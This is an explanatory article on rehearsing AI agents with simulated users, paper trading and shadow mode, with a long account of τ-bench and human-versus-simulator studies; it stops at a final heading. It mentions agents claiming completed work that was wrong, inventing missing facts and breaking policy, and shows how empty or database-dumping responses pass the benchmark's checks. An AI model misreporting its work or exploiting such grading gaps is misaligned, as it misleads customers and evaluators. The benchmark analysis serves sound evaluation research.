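# Simulated users, paper trading and shadow mode: what rehearsing an AI agent's live interactions can establish

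## Why interactive tasks are rehearsed, and what each kind of rehearsal replaces

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Some of its tasks are interactive, meaning that what it should do next depends on how a counterparty responds. The counterparty may be a customer, a supplier, a patient or a whole market. Developers commonly rehearse such tasks before they let an agent perform them. A rehearsal is any run of an interactive task in which the agent's actions have no real effect, because a program plays the counterparty, the money is pretend, or a person does the real work and nobody acts on the agent's output.

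A lot of work needs no rehearsal because someone can check it before it takes effect. A reviewer can read an entire draft contract before anyone signs it and easily send it back, but a negotiation has no draft to check before it happens.

### A refund in six messages

Suppose a small manufacturer buys 200 water pumps at £60 each, and 30 of them arrive with cracked housings. The firm gives an agent the job of recovering £1,800 from the supplier by email, which will take six messages. In the first message, the agent reports the damage and asks for the money. The supplier asks for photographs. In the second, the agent sends them and repeats the request. The supplier might then pay, offer £900 of credit against the next order, blame the haulier, or argue that the photographs show forklift damage. Each reply calls for a different third message, and the supplier's actual reply will exist only if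 the agent sends the second message to the real supplier.

A reviewer could try to approve every branch in advance. If each reply were a yes, a no, a counter-offer or a request for evidence, the reviewer would have one draft of message one to read, four of message two, sixteen of message three, and so on up to 1,024 of message six, for a total of 1,365 drafts for a single claim. Real replies vary more than this, since £900 in cash and £900 in credit are both counter-offers but call for different answers.

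A reviewer can approve each message as the agent writes it, and a firm may well prefer this for a large claim. But the reviewer then becomes a second negotiator on every claim, and a careful reading of the fourth message can't take back a concession in the first that a few pumps may have fallen over in the firm's own warehouse. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the safety and security of agents, note that a minor error early in an agent's run can cascade into actions with large consequences. They list long chains of decisions with side effects as one difference between an agent and a model that answers one question at a time.

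The firm can also set limits, for instance that the agent must not accept less than £1,200 or threaten to sue. These limits rule out some bad outcomes, but the agent could still bargain badly within them, such as by dropping to £1,200 at the first refusal.

The remaining option is to judge the agent instead of the exchange. A pre-deployment review uses evidence gathered before live use to decide whether an agent may act for real. Qi and colleagues call much the same step "release gating" and recommend choosing measurements that suit the situation in which the agent will work. For the refund agent, the evidence has to come from negotiations that never reached a supplier, which developers can produce in several ways.

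### Stand-ins for the supplier, the money and the decision

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human user in a conversation with the agent. For the refund, a developer would brief the simulator to play the supplier's accounts manager, who has already had two complaints about this batch and may offer credit freely but needs a director's approval for cash above £1,000. The agent sends the first message, the simulator replies, and the two continue until they settle or give up. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, works this way, with a language model as the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulators can also supply the user's verdict on how well the agent did.

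When a program plays the supplier, the developer can stop the conversation after message two, try one version of message three, then go back and try another. The developer can also run the same claim a hundred times, or run it with a ruder accounts manager. But every reaction comes from a model, and the brief it follows is based on the developer's own guess about what suppliers want.

Researchers had to work to keep a simulated user to one purpose. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes an early simulator for spoken dialogue systems, such as those that take flight bookings by telephone. Using probabilities taken from records of real calls, it chose the most likely user action given only the system's previous action. In the survey's example, the system asks the simulated caller where it is flying from and gets the answer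 New York, then asks where it wants to go and gets New York again. Each answer suits its question, but the two are inconsistent. A supplier simulated this way might deny the cracks in one email and apologise for them in the next. Later designs added a fixed goal and a memory of what the simulated caller had already said. A language model gets the goal from its written brief and the memory from the conversation so far.

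Paper trading is trading at current market prices with pretend money. A refund claim has no market price, so the closest example is a related task. Suppose the supplier pays in US dollars, and the agent must decide when to change them into pounds. In a paper-trading run, the agent watches the live exchange rate and issues orders as it normally would, but a program intercepts each order, records a sale at the quoted rate and adjusts a pretend balance. The prices are real and arrive one by one, so neither the agent nor its developer can look up the next one. The run leaves out real money and any effect the order would have on the market. That effect is close to zero for a couple of thousand dollars, but a large purchase of a rarely traded asset would raise the price the buyer pays, so a pretend purchase at the quoted price makes the agent's result look better than it would have been.

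Traders often test a method on recorded past prices, which is called a backtest, before paper trading it, and then trade a small sum of real money.

In shadow mode, a system runs on real incoming cases while people, or an older system, make the decisions that count. Here, an employee of the pump buyer conducts the real negotiation. The agent receives a copy of each email from the supplier and drafts a reply, which nobody sends. In its second message, the agent set a deadline for a full refund, but the employee politely asked for some credit, and the supplier agreed to that. The agent must now draft its third message for a conversation that the employee has led. Its developer can usefully compare the agent's six drafts with six emails from an experienced person, but never sees how the supplier would have responded to the deadline.

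Shadow mode works only if the agent's output does not affect the live interaction. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, a plan for testing remotely operated airport towers, defines a passive shadow trial as one in which the new system does not interfere and plays no active part in managing traffic. In medicine this is called a silent trial, and clinicians do not see the output. If the employee in the refund case borrows a line from the agent's drafts, the agent has begun to influence the supplier, and the comparison no longer separates the employee's negotiating from the agent's.

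The table compares these methods with a live pilot, in which the agent first acts for real, on only a few cases and with capped stakes, for example ten refund claims of under £200 each.

| Method | Are the incoming cases real? | Does the counterparty react to the agent's own actions? | Are the stakes real? | Can the run be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User simulator | Usually not; developers write them or adapt old records | Yes, but a model produces the reaction | No | Yes, from the start or from any message |
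| Paper trading | Yes, current market prices | No; prices move as if the agent had placed no order | No | No; a replay of the same prices is a backtest |
| Shadow mode | Yes | No; the counterparty answers whoever is doing the job | Not for the agent's output, which nobody uses | Not live, though a later version can run on the recorded cases |
| Live pilot | Yes, but few | Yes | Yes, up to the cap | No |

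Only the live pilot combines real cases with a real counterparty's reactions to the agent. No rehearsal could do this, because once a real supplier reads message two and answers it, the agent's action has had a real effect and the run is no longer a rehearsal. Developers can hire people to play the supplier, which adds human reactions, but those people will not lose £1,800 if they give way.

### Open loop, closed loop and the gap

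The column about reactions matches the distinction engineers make between open-loop and closed-loop tests. A test is closed loop if the agent's actions change what it sees next, and open loop if they don't. Shadow mode and backtests are open loop, while conversations with a user simulator and live pilots are closed loop. Paper trading is open loop with respect to the market, although the agent's orders do change its simulated balance.

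Shadow mode would lose very little if the firm wanted the agent only to sort incoming damage claims into valid and invalid, because its verdict on one claim would not alter the next. In a negotiation, each message affects the reply, and collecting more records does not solve this problem. Schatzmann and colleagues explain that a system learning from a fixed collection of old dialogues can use only the moves that somebody tried during the recording. The collection holds no replies to new moves, and it may not contain the best way of handling the conversation. One research group they cite was working with about 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states (a state is roughly a summary of where the conversation has got to), while the available collections typically held about a thousand annotated dialogues. A firm with a thousand old refund negotiations on file has the same difficulty, because its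 records show how each supplier answered what an employee wrote, but not how the supplier would have answered a firmer message.

Simulation gets round this in two steps. Developers first fit a model of the user to the old dialogues, then let the new system talk to that model, which will reply to any move, including moves absent from the records. Schatzmann and colleagues attach the condition that the user model must be reliable in unseen situations. This condition is demanding because there are no records of the new moves to check the model against, and a simulated supplier will answer the unprecedented message three as fluently as it answered message one.

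The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an agent performs in rehearsal and how it performs live. If the refund agent recovered the full sum in 80 of 100 simulated claims and in 50 of 100 comparable real ones, the gap would be 30 percentage points. An agent can also do better live than in rehearsal, since a developer may have written a simulated supplier who is more stubborn than most real ones. A gap can arise in a closed-loop rehearsal because the simulated reactions are wrong, and in an open-loop rehearsal because there are no reactions to the agent's actions. Invented cases can add to the gap if they are easier or tidier than real ones.

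Measuring the gap between simulated and live performance requires live results, which an agent doesn't yet have at a pre-deployment review. A reviewer with 80 simulated successes out of 100 therefore has to estimate the live success rate from earlier versions of the agent, or from other agents that went through both rehearsal and live use.

### Where the methods came from

All of these methods are older than language-model agents. *Paper Trading*, a guide on DayTrading.com, traces the name to people writing imaginary trades in a notebook and following them through newspaper stock quotes. Shadow mode was in use in air traffic management by the mid-1990s. Denery and Erzberger (1995), in *The Center-TRACON Automation System*, report that NASA ran software for advising controllers on landing order, runways and spacing in "shadow-mode" on live traffic, and held back operational tests until the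 team had resolved the design problems found through simulation and shadowing. The same year, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved control programs for a small wheeled robot in simulation and loaded them onto the real machine to compare its behaviour. They quote an earlier warning from Rodney Brooks, who thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. User simulators come from research on spoken dialogue. According to *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, researchers first proposed them for assessing a system before its public release, and from the late 1990s also used them to improve the system's strategy. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini suggested the first statistical version in 1997, and more elaborate ones followed in the 2000s. Simulators have since come to use language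 models, and Zhou and colleagues borrow the roboticists' term, sim-to-real gap, for the difference between these simulators and people. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues had already raised this concern about dialogue research in 2005, remarking in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely tested strategies learned from simulated users on real ones.

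## τ-bench: a language model plays the customer

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024, and AI developers have since used it widely to compare their models. The name stands for tool, agent and user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) designed the benchmark to test whether an agent can deal with a human user and follow a company's own rules, two abilities that earlier benchmarks had left out. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

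### One conversation from start to finish

Every task gives the simulated customer a written brief that the agent never sees. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a retail example in *τ²-Bench*. The customer, Ivan Hernandez of San Diego, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel one item, an air purifier. If the shop can't cancel the purifier alone, he will cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise he keeps everything. He doesn't remember his email address, and he is polite, concise and firm. Under general guidelines, the simulator must write one message at a time, hold back facts until the agent asks for them, and never invent anything the brief leaves out.

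The agent gets a different document, the shop's policy, and tools, which are functions it can call to read or change the shop's database. The database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Six tools read it and seven change it. Under the policy, the agent must first identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode. It may cancel a pending order or change the order's address, payment method or product options, but it may not remove individual items from it. The refund for a cancelled order goes back to the original payment method. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

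At each turn, the agent either calls one tool or sends one message. A tool call returns a result from the database, while a message goes to the simulator, which writes the customer's reply. Suppose Hernandez's order is still pending and he paid by credit card. He starts by asking about delivery. The agent asks for his email address, learns that he has forgotten it, and finds his account by name and postcode. It looks up the order and tells him it hasn't shipped. He asks to remove the purifier, and the agent refuses. He then asks to cancel the whole order and be refunded on a gift card, which the agent also has to refuse. He decides to keep the order, and the simulator outputs a marker that ends the conversation. A hastier agent might cancel the order as soon as he asks, and only then tell him that the refund will go to his credit card.

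After the last turn, a program compares the database with the goal state that an annotator decided the conversation should produce. Here, the order should still be pending. For some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for particular text that the customer needed. An agent can reach the goal state in any words, and nobody has to judge whether a reply sounded helpful. But the check is only fair if the annotator's goal state is correct and no other would have been acceptable.

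### Succeeding every time

One successful run shows little about how an agent will handle the next customer with the same problem. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The overall score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

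An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 0.75. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those runs, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32. That method overstates reliability on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here pass@4 is 1, since only two runs failed. That measure suits a programmer who can try four drafts of some code and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit customer service, where a failed attempt may already have cancelled a customer's flight.

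In the first results, Yao and colleagues found that the best agents of mid-2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and that pass^8 in retail was below 25%. The leaderboard on *τ-bench*'s GitHub page gives GPT-4o a pass^1 of 0.42 and a pass^4 of 0.20 on the airline tasks. If the model had had a 42% chance of success on every task, pass^4 would have been about 0.03, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. A firm could respond, for instance, by giving the agent only the kinds of request it handles reliably.

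The simulator's randomness also affects pass^k. The customer may mention a second passenger at the start of one run, but in the next only after the agent has priced a ticket for one. If the agent passes the first run and fails the second, the difference counts as the agent's inconsistency. Barres and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for both the agent and the customer to make runs more repeatable. A perfectly repeatable customer would remove this problem, but then the k attempts would test the agent against only one way of making the request.

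### A customer with a phone to fix

The shop and airline customers can only talk. In τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, Barres and colleagues added technical support for a telephone company, where the customer has tools as well. In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. Before the conversation starts, a program switches his simulated phone to airplane mode and unseats its SIM card, and his brief mentions neither. The agent can look up his account but can't touch the phone. It has to ask him to check the phone's status, then turn off airplane mode and, when there is still no signal, reseat the SIM card. Each time, the simulator calls the matching function on the mock phone and reports the result. The agent passes if the phone ends up connected.

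Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone itself, with no customer involved. When the agent had to converse with a customer instead, pass^1 fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models. A test without a customer would have missed these failures.

Agents also tended to do better when the brief described the customer as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones than as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and interrupts with anxious questions. When the brief described no character, they did about as well as with the librarian, or worse. A developer who leaves the description blank therefore can't assume that the simulated customer will be average.

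To find out how often the simulator made errors, two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They checked whether each customer turn followed the guidelines and the brief, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example by having the customer ask for something that contradicted his goal.

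| Domain | Conversations read | With any simulator error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telephone figures to the mock phone. The phone's state determines what the customer can truthfully report, so the simulator relies less on interpreting a long written brief.

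The airline figure has a large effect on pass^k. If critical errors fell at random in 13% of conversations, an agent that never made a mistake would have a 0.87<sup>4</sup> chance, about 57%, of passing the same task four times in a row. If the errors clustered on a few tasks, the average pass^4 would be higher, but the scores on those tasks would reflect the simulator's errors rather than the agent's ability. Errors can also help the agent. A customer who gives a detail before the agent asks for it breaks the guidelines, but the annotators' scheme would class the error as benign because the agent can still finish the task.

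### An agent that does nothing scores 38%

Some of the briefs ask for things the policy forbids, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. These tasks are useful because a real agent has to turn down persistent customers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a comparison of scoring methods from November 2026, used the airline and retail tasks partly because so many of them call for a refusal. It also treats the database as the place to observe what an agent has committed to. But the database is unchanged after a correct refusal, just as it is if the agent never responds.

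Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o on the airline set. Because it passes the same tasks every time, its pass^4 is also 38%, nearly twice GPT-4o's 20% on the leaderboard. An agent that dumped the whole database into the chat passed a few more tasks, since the program only searches the agent's messages for the right words. Its totals were 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

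*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs of 14 models on the 50 airline tasks, all using the same general-purpose software to connect the model to its tools. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, while GPT-5 (30%) and o3 (20%) scored lower than an agent that does nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, but as few as eight of them may have required the agent to do anything. A reviewer could avoid being misled by asking for a separate score on the refusal tasks, alongside the do-nothing score.

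Other faults lowered scores. For *SABER* (2025), a study from Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and found answer keys that broke the benchmark's own policies. In one airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows the certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In another task, the key accepted a new booking only if it had no checked bags, although a booking with three free bags would have been equally valid.

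Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline briefs and 53 of the 115 retail briefs lacked necessary detail. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, only one of which leads to a pass. They estimated that the faults had capped scores at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail. They corrected the keys, added detail to the briefs, and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs.

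| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks after they were repaired. A firm choosing between these models on the original scores would have rejected it. Some of the increase probably comes from the fuller briefs, since the agent has less to find out when the customer names the right card. Researchers at Princeton University, who run a public leaderboard, removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their *τ-bench (airline, original)* page flags 24 of the 50 tasks, and the best agent there scores 58.8% on the full set. On the 26 tasks that remain in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the best score is 83.1%.

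### Corrected tasks, a bank and a bad phone line

Sierra included many of these corrections in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, credits the Amazon audit and contributors including Anthropic, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench* reports more than 75 task fixes. The older domains were becoming easy by then. Sierra reported in 2026 that leading models routinely passed 80% of the airline, retail and telephone-support tasks on the first try.

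The new version adds a bank, with 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. To resolve a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy in these documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. When Sierra gave it the relevant documents, pass^1 rose only to about 40%, so finding them was not its only difficulty. An agent that passes 80% of the retail tasks could therefore be a poor choice for a bank.

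τ³-bench also replaces typed messages with speech for the older tasks. The simulated caller may have an accent and ring from a noisy coffee shop over a poor connection. A separate language-model policy decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt, give way or murmur agreement. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't identify the caller and the rest of the task fails. In Sierra's launch tests, voice agents from three providers passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with noise and interruptions. A text model without extended reasoning passed about 54%, and the best text models about 85%.

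Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score for voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. That was still well below the best text score, so a firm planning a telephone service would overestimate its agent if it rehearsed only in text.

### Giving the customer less to say

The mock phone reduced simulator errors by controlling what the customer could observe. Developers can also control what the customer knows. At one extreme, a test called BFCL v3 sends prewritten user messages at set points in the conversation. The user is the same in every run but can't answer a question the developer did not expect. τ-bench's original customers are near the other extreme. They follow a brief but have considerable freedom in how they steer the conversation and when they end it.

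Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) took a middle approach in *AppWorld-UL*, which has 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. They began with tasks an agent could complete alone, then removed a fact or added an obstacle. For example, "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" becomes a request to return the shirt bought last week, and the account now has several shirts bought that week. The missing fact goes into a short list of question-and-answer pairs that only the simulated user can see.

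When the agent asks something, the simulator checks whether the question matches a pair on the list. If it does, the simulator gives that answer in its own words. If not, it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. The simulator records which pairs it has used, so a program can check whether the agent asked for everything it needed as well as whether it finished the task, and an agent that guesses the right shirt without asking doesn't pass.

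Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulator's replies and judged four wrong, or 1.3%. This is a rate per reply, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates per conversation that Barres and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with three different models as the user, and its score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%. They consider this variation minimal, but the 5.3-point range is not much smaller than the 6.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and scored 48.6%. A comparison between two close competitors could therefore depend on which model plays the user.

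This design can measure how much of the difficulty comes from having to ask the user for missing facts. The GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1% when it was given all the missing facts at the start, and fell to 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything. In many failed runs, the agent never noticed that something was missing, or noticed and made up an answer.

The restriction is a drawback because the list contains only the gaps that Chen and colleagues created. A human customer may misremember which shirt it was, answer a different question from the one the agent asked, or give up halfway. An agent can pass all 516 tasks without encountering a customer who does any of these things.

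## τ-bench with people as the customers

Two research groups have run τ-bench with people playing the customer. Each group used a single agent throughout and kept the benchmark's automatic check, so any difference in the agent's score within a study comes from either chance or who played the customer.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a customer's brief in a side panel, chatted with the agent, typed a command to stop, and filled in a survey. One brief, for instance, was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It then did the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. Eighteen were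 commercial models, nine had open weights, and the other four had been trained specifically to behave like users or like people.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, a sim-to-real gap of about 14 percentage points. It scored below 63.6% with all four specialised models.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it couldn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated customer took three turns, while the participant took eight.

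The same habits appear in the averages:

| Share of the customer's messages that… | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach ("instead", "on second thought") | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent on an "easy mode". They didn't vary the simulators' habits one at a time, so their data don't show which habit raised the agent's success. Fuller answers are a more likely cause than politeness, because the agent needs the customer's details to find an order.

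### The User-Sim Index

To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification (questions and expressions of doubt), and reactions to errors. A program counts words and patterns in the customer's messages, then scores each feature as 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the model's rate and H is the rate among people. Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for very short messages.

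The fifth score comes from calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty. They took the absolute difference between the two rates in each band, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. An error of 0.10 means the rates differ by 10 percentage points on average, and contributes a score of 90 to the index. For the sixth score, the simulator fills in the same survey as the participants, and the score falls as its answers differ more from theirs.

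| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Calibration (error) | 91.9 (0.081) | 88.1 (0.119) | 91.9 (0.081) |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

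People score below 100 because the three groups of participants differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. Communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between its score and people's, the survey for 23%, and calibration for only 4%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, yet its calibration error was as low as the error between one group of people and another. An agent's overall success rates with a simulator and with people can't differ by more than the calibration error, so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were within about 8 points of each other. A firm that only wants to know how often its agent will succeed could reasonably prefer it to the top-ranked simulator. But a low calibration error can hide mistakes, because if a simulator makes one task too easy and another in the same band too hard, the two mistakes cancel out.

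The score for reactions to errors is also easy to misread, because the program counts frustration, accusations and changes of approach in every message, whether or not the agent has just made an error. For example, a customer who says "instead" because the blue shirt is sold out adds to the count.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer despite the instruction. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist,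 but developers can't assume that telling a simulator to behave like a real customer will help.

### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They were about as likely to report success when the conversation had failed τ-bench's automatic check of the database as when it had passed. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

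The two can differ for good reasons. A customer can't see the database, so an agent that exchanges the wrong keyboard and says everything is done will seem to have succeeded. So will an agent that breaks the shop's policy in the customer's favour. A conversation can also pass the check when the agent refuses the customer's request. The survey let participants answer that policy had ruled out their request and the agent had explained this clearly, and 81% of the conversations with that answer passed, so correct refusals probably account for some of the 33%. Faulty answer keys, which Cuadron and colleagues found in the same tasks, must also account for some of the disagreement.

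A simulated customer's ratings are a poor substitute for people's. GPT-5.1, playing the customer, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a question with three possible answers. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, though it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as complete. A satisfaction score from a simulator is therefore likely to be too high.

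### Eighteen tasks and four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer, running all 115 tasks three times each. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

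The difference of about 9 points is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Sonnet 4.5 might be a more capable customer, or its training data might have included the benchmark's tasks. Either way, a developer could raise an agent's published score by 9 points without changing the agent.

For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how many runs the agent passed, from none to all five, and took three tasks from each level, 18 in total. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. Most groups had about 40 people, and about 220 people took part in the United States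 altogether.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants. The simulated average on these tasks was exactly 50%, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. The 45.2% also isn't comparable with the 67.8% on the full retail set, which has a different mix of tasks. This study therefore doesn't show whether simulated customers are easier than people overall, and its main evidence is the difference at each level.

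Calibration error for the American participants was 15.1 points. The biggest differences were on tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs, where the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks it had passed in three of five runs (60%), where the agent succeeded with 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers understate the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderate ones.

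### How much five runs can establish

Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of completing a certain task. It will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then enter the study with a simulated score of 0%. In later conversations the agent will pass about one time in five, so the simulator will seem to have underestimated it. This is regression to the mean. When researchers select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next measurement tends to be less extreme.

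The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' true chances of success are distributed. If those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a task that passed k of five runs would pass (k + 1)/7 of later runs on average. Tasks that passed none of the five would pass about 14% of later runs, and tasks that passed all five would pass about 86%. Comparing the original five runs with many new runs by the same simulator would give a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues measured.

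On the hardest tasks, regression to the mean would account for about 14 of the 31 points by which the pass rate with people exceeded the rate with the simulator. It explains much less of the gap on the moderate tasks. A task passed in three of five runs should be passed in about 57% of later ones, but the pass rate with people was 39.0%, which leaves about 18 points unexplained. These tasks seem to have been harder with people, but there were only three, and a single confusing brief could produce much of the difference.

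Another experiment by Seshadri and colleagues provides a check on the assumption. They told the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly, repeated the five runs, and found that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the simulator's manner. But if true chances of success are evenly spread, about 11 tasks would move even if the five runs were repeated with the same prompt. The new prompt also raised or lowered calibration error by between 0.3 and 6.2 points, depending on the group of participants. Because so many tasks can change level by chance, these differences may be due to chance too.

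Five more runs with the original prompt, used only for the comparison with people, would have removed the bias from selection. Zhou and colleagues based each task's difficulty on the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, so their calibration errors are much less prone to this bias.

### Dialect and age

Regression to the mean can't explain differences between groups of people who did the same tasks. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited a group of White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and a group of Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English.

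| Age | Standard American English: agent's success | Calibration error (points) | African American Vernacular English: agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The overall difference in success was 11.2 points. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English, a statistically significant difference. Among people aged 55 and over the gap was nearly 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

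The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because race and dialect varied together. The two groups wrote very similar messages on the features the researchers counted, with each message about 12 words long and about one in five of them polite. But the agent chose the right kind of action and got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English.

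Calibration error was higher for the group with lower success partly because Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups with the same simulated results. For speakers of Standard American English, the error was 11.7 points, not far above the 8.6 that regression might produce. The single simulated score happened to match their results fairly well, but it did not show that the agent would do much worse with other customers.

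Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones and hardly changed for Nigerian ones. These results are weak support for using a simulated customer with a Kenyan name and city to test how an agent would perform with Kenyan customers.

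### The participants were playing a part too

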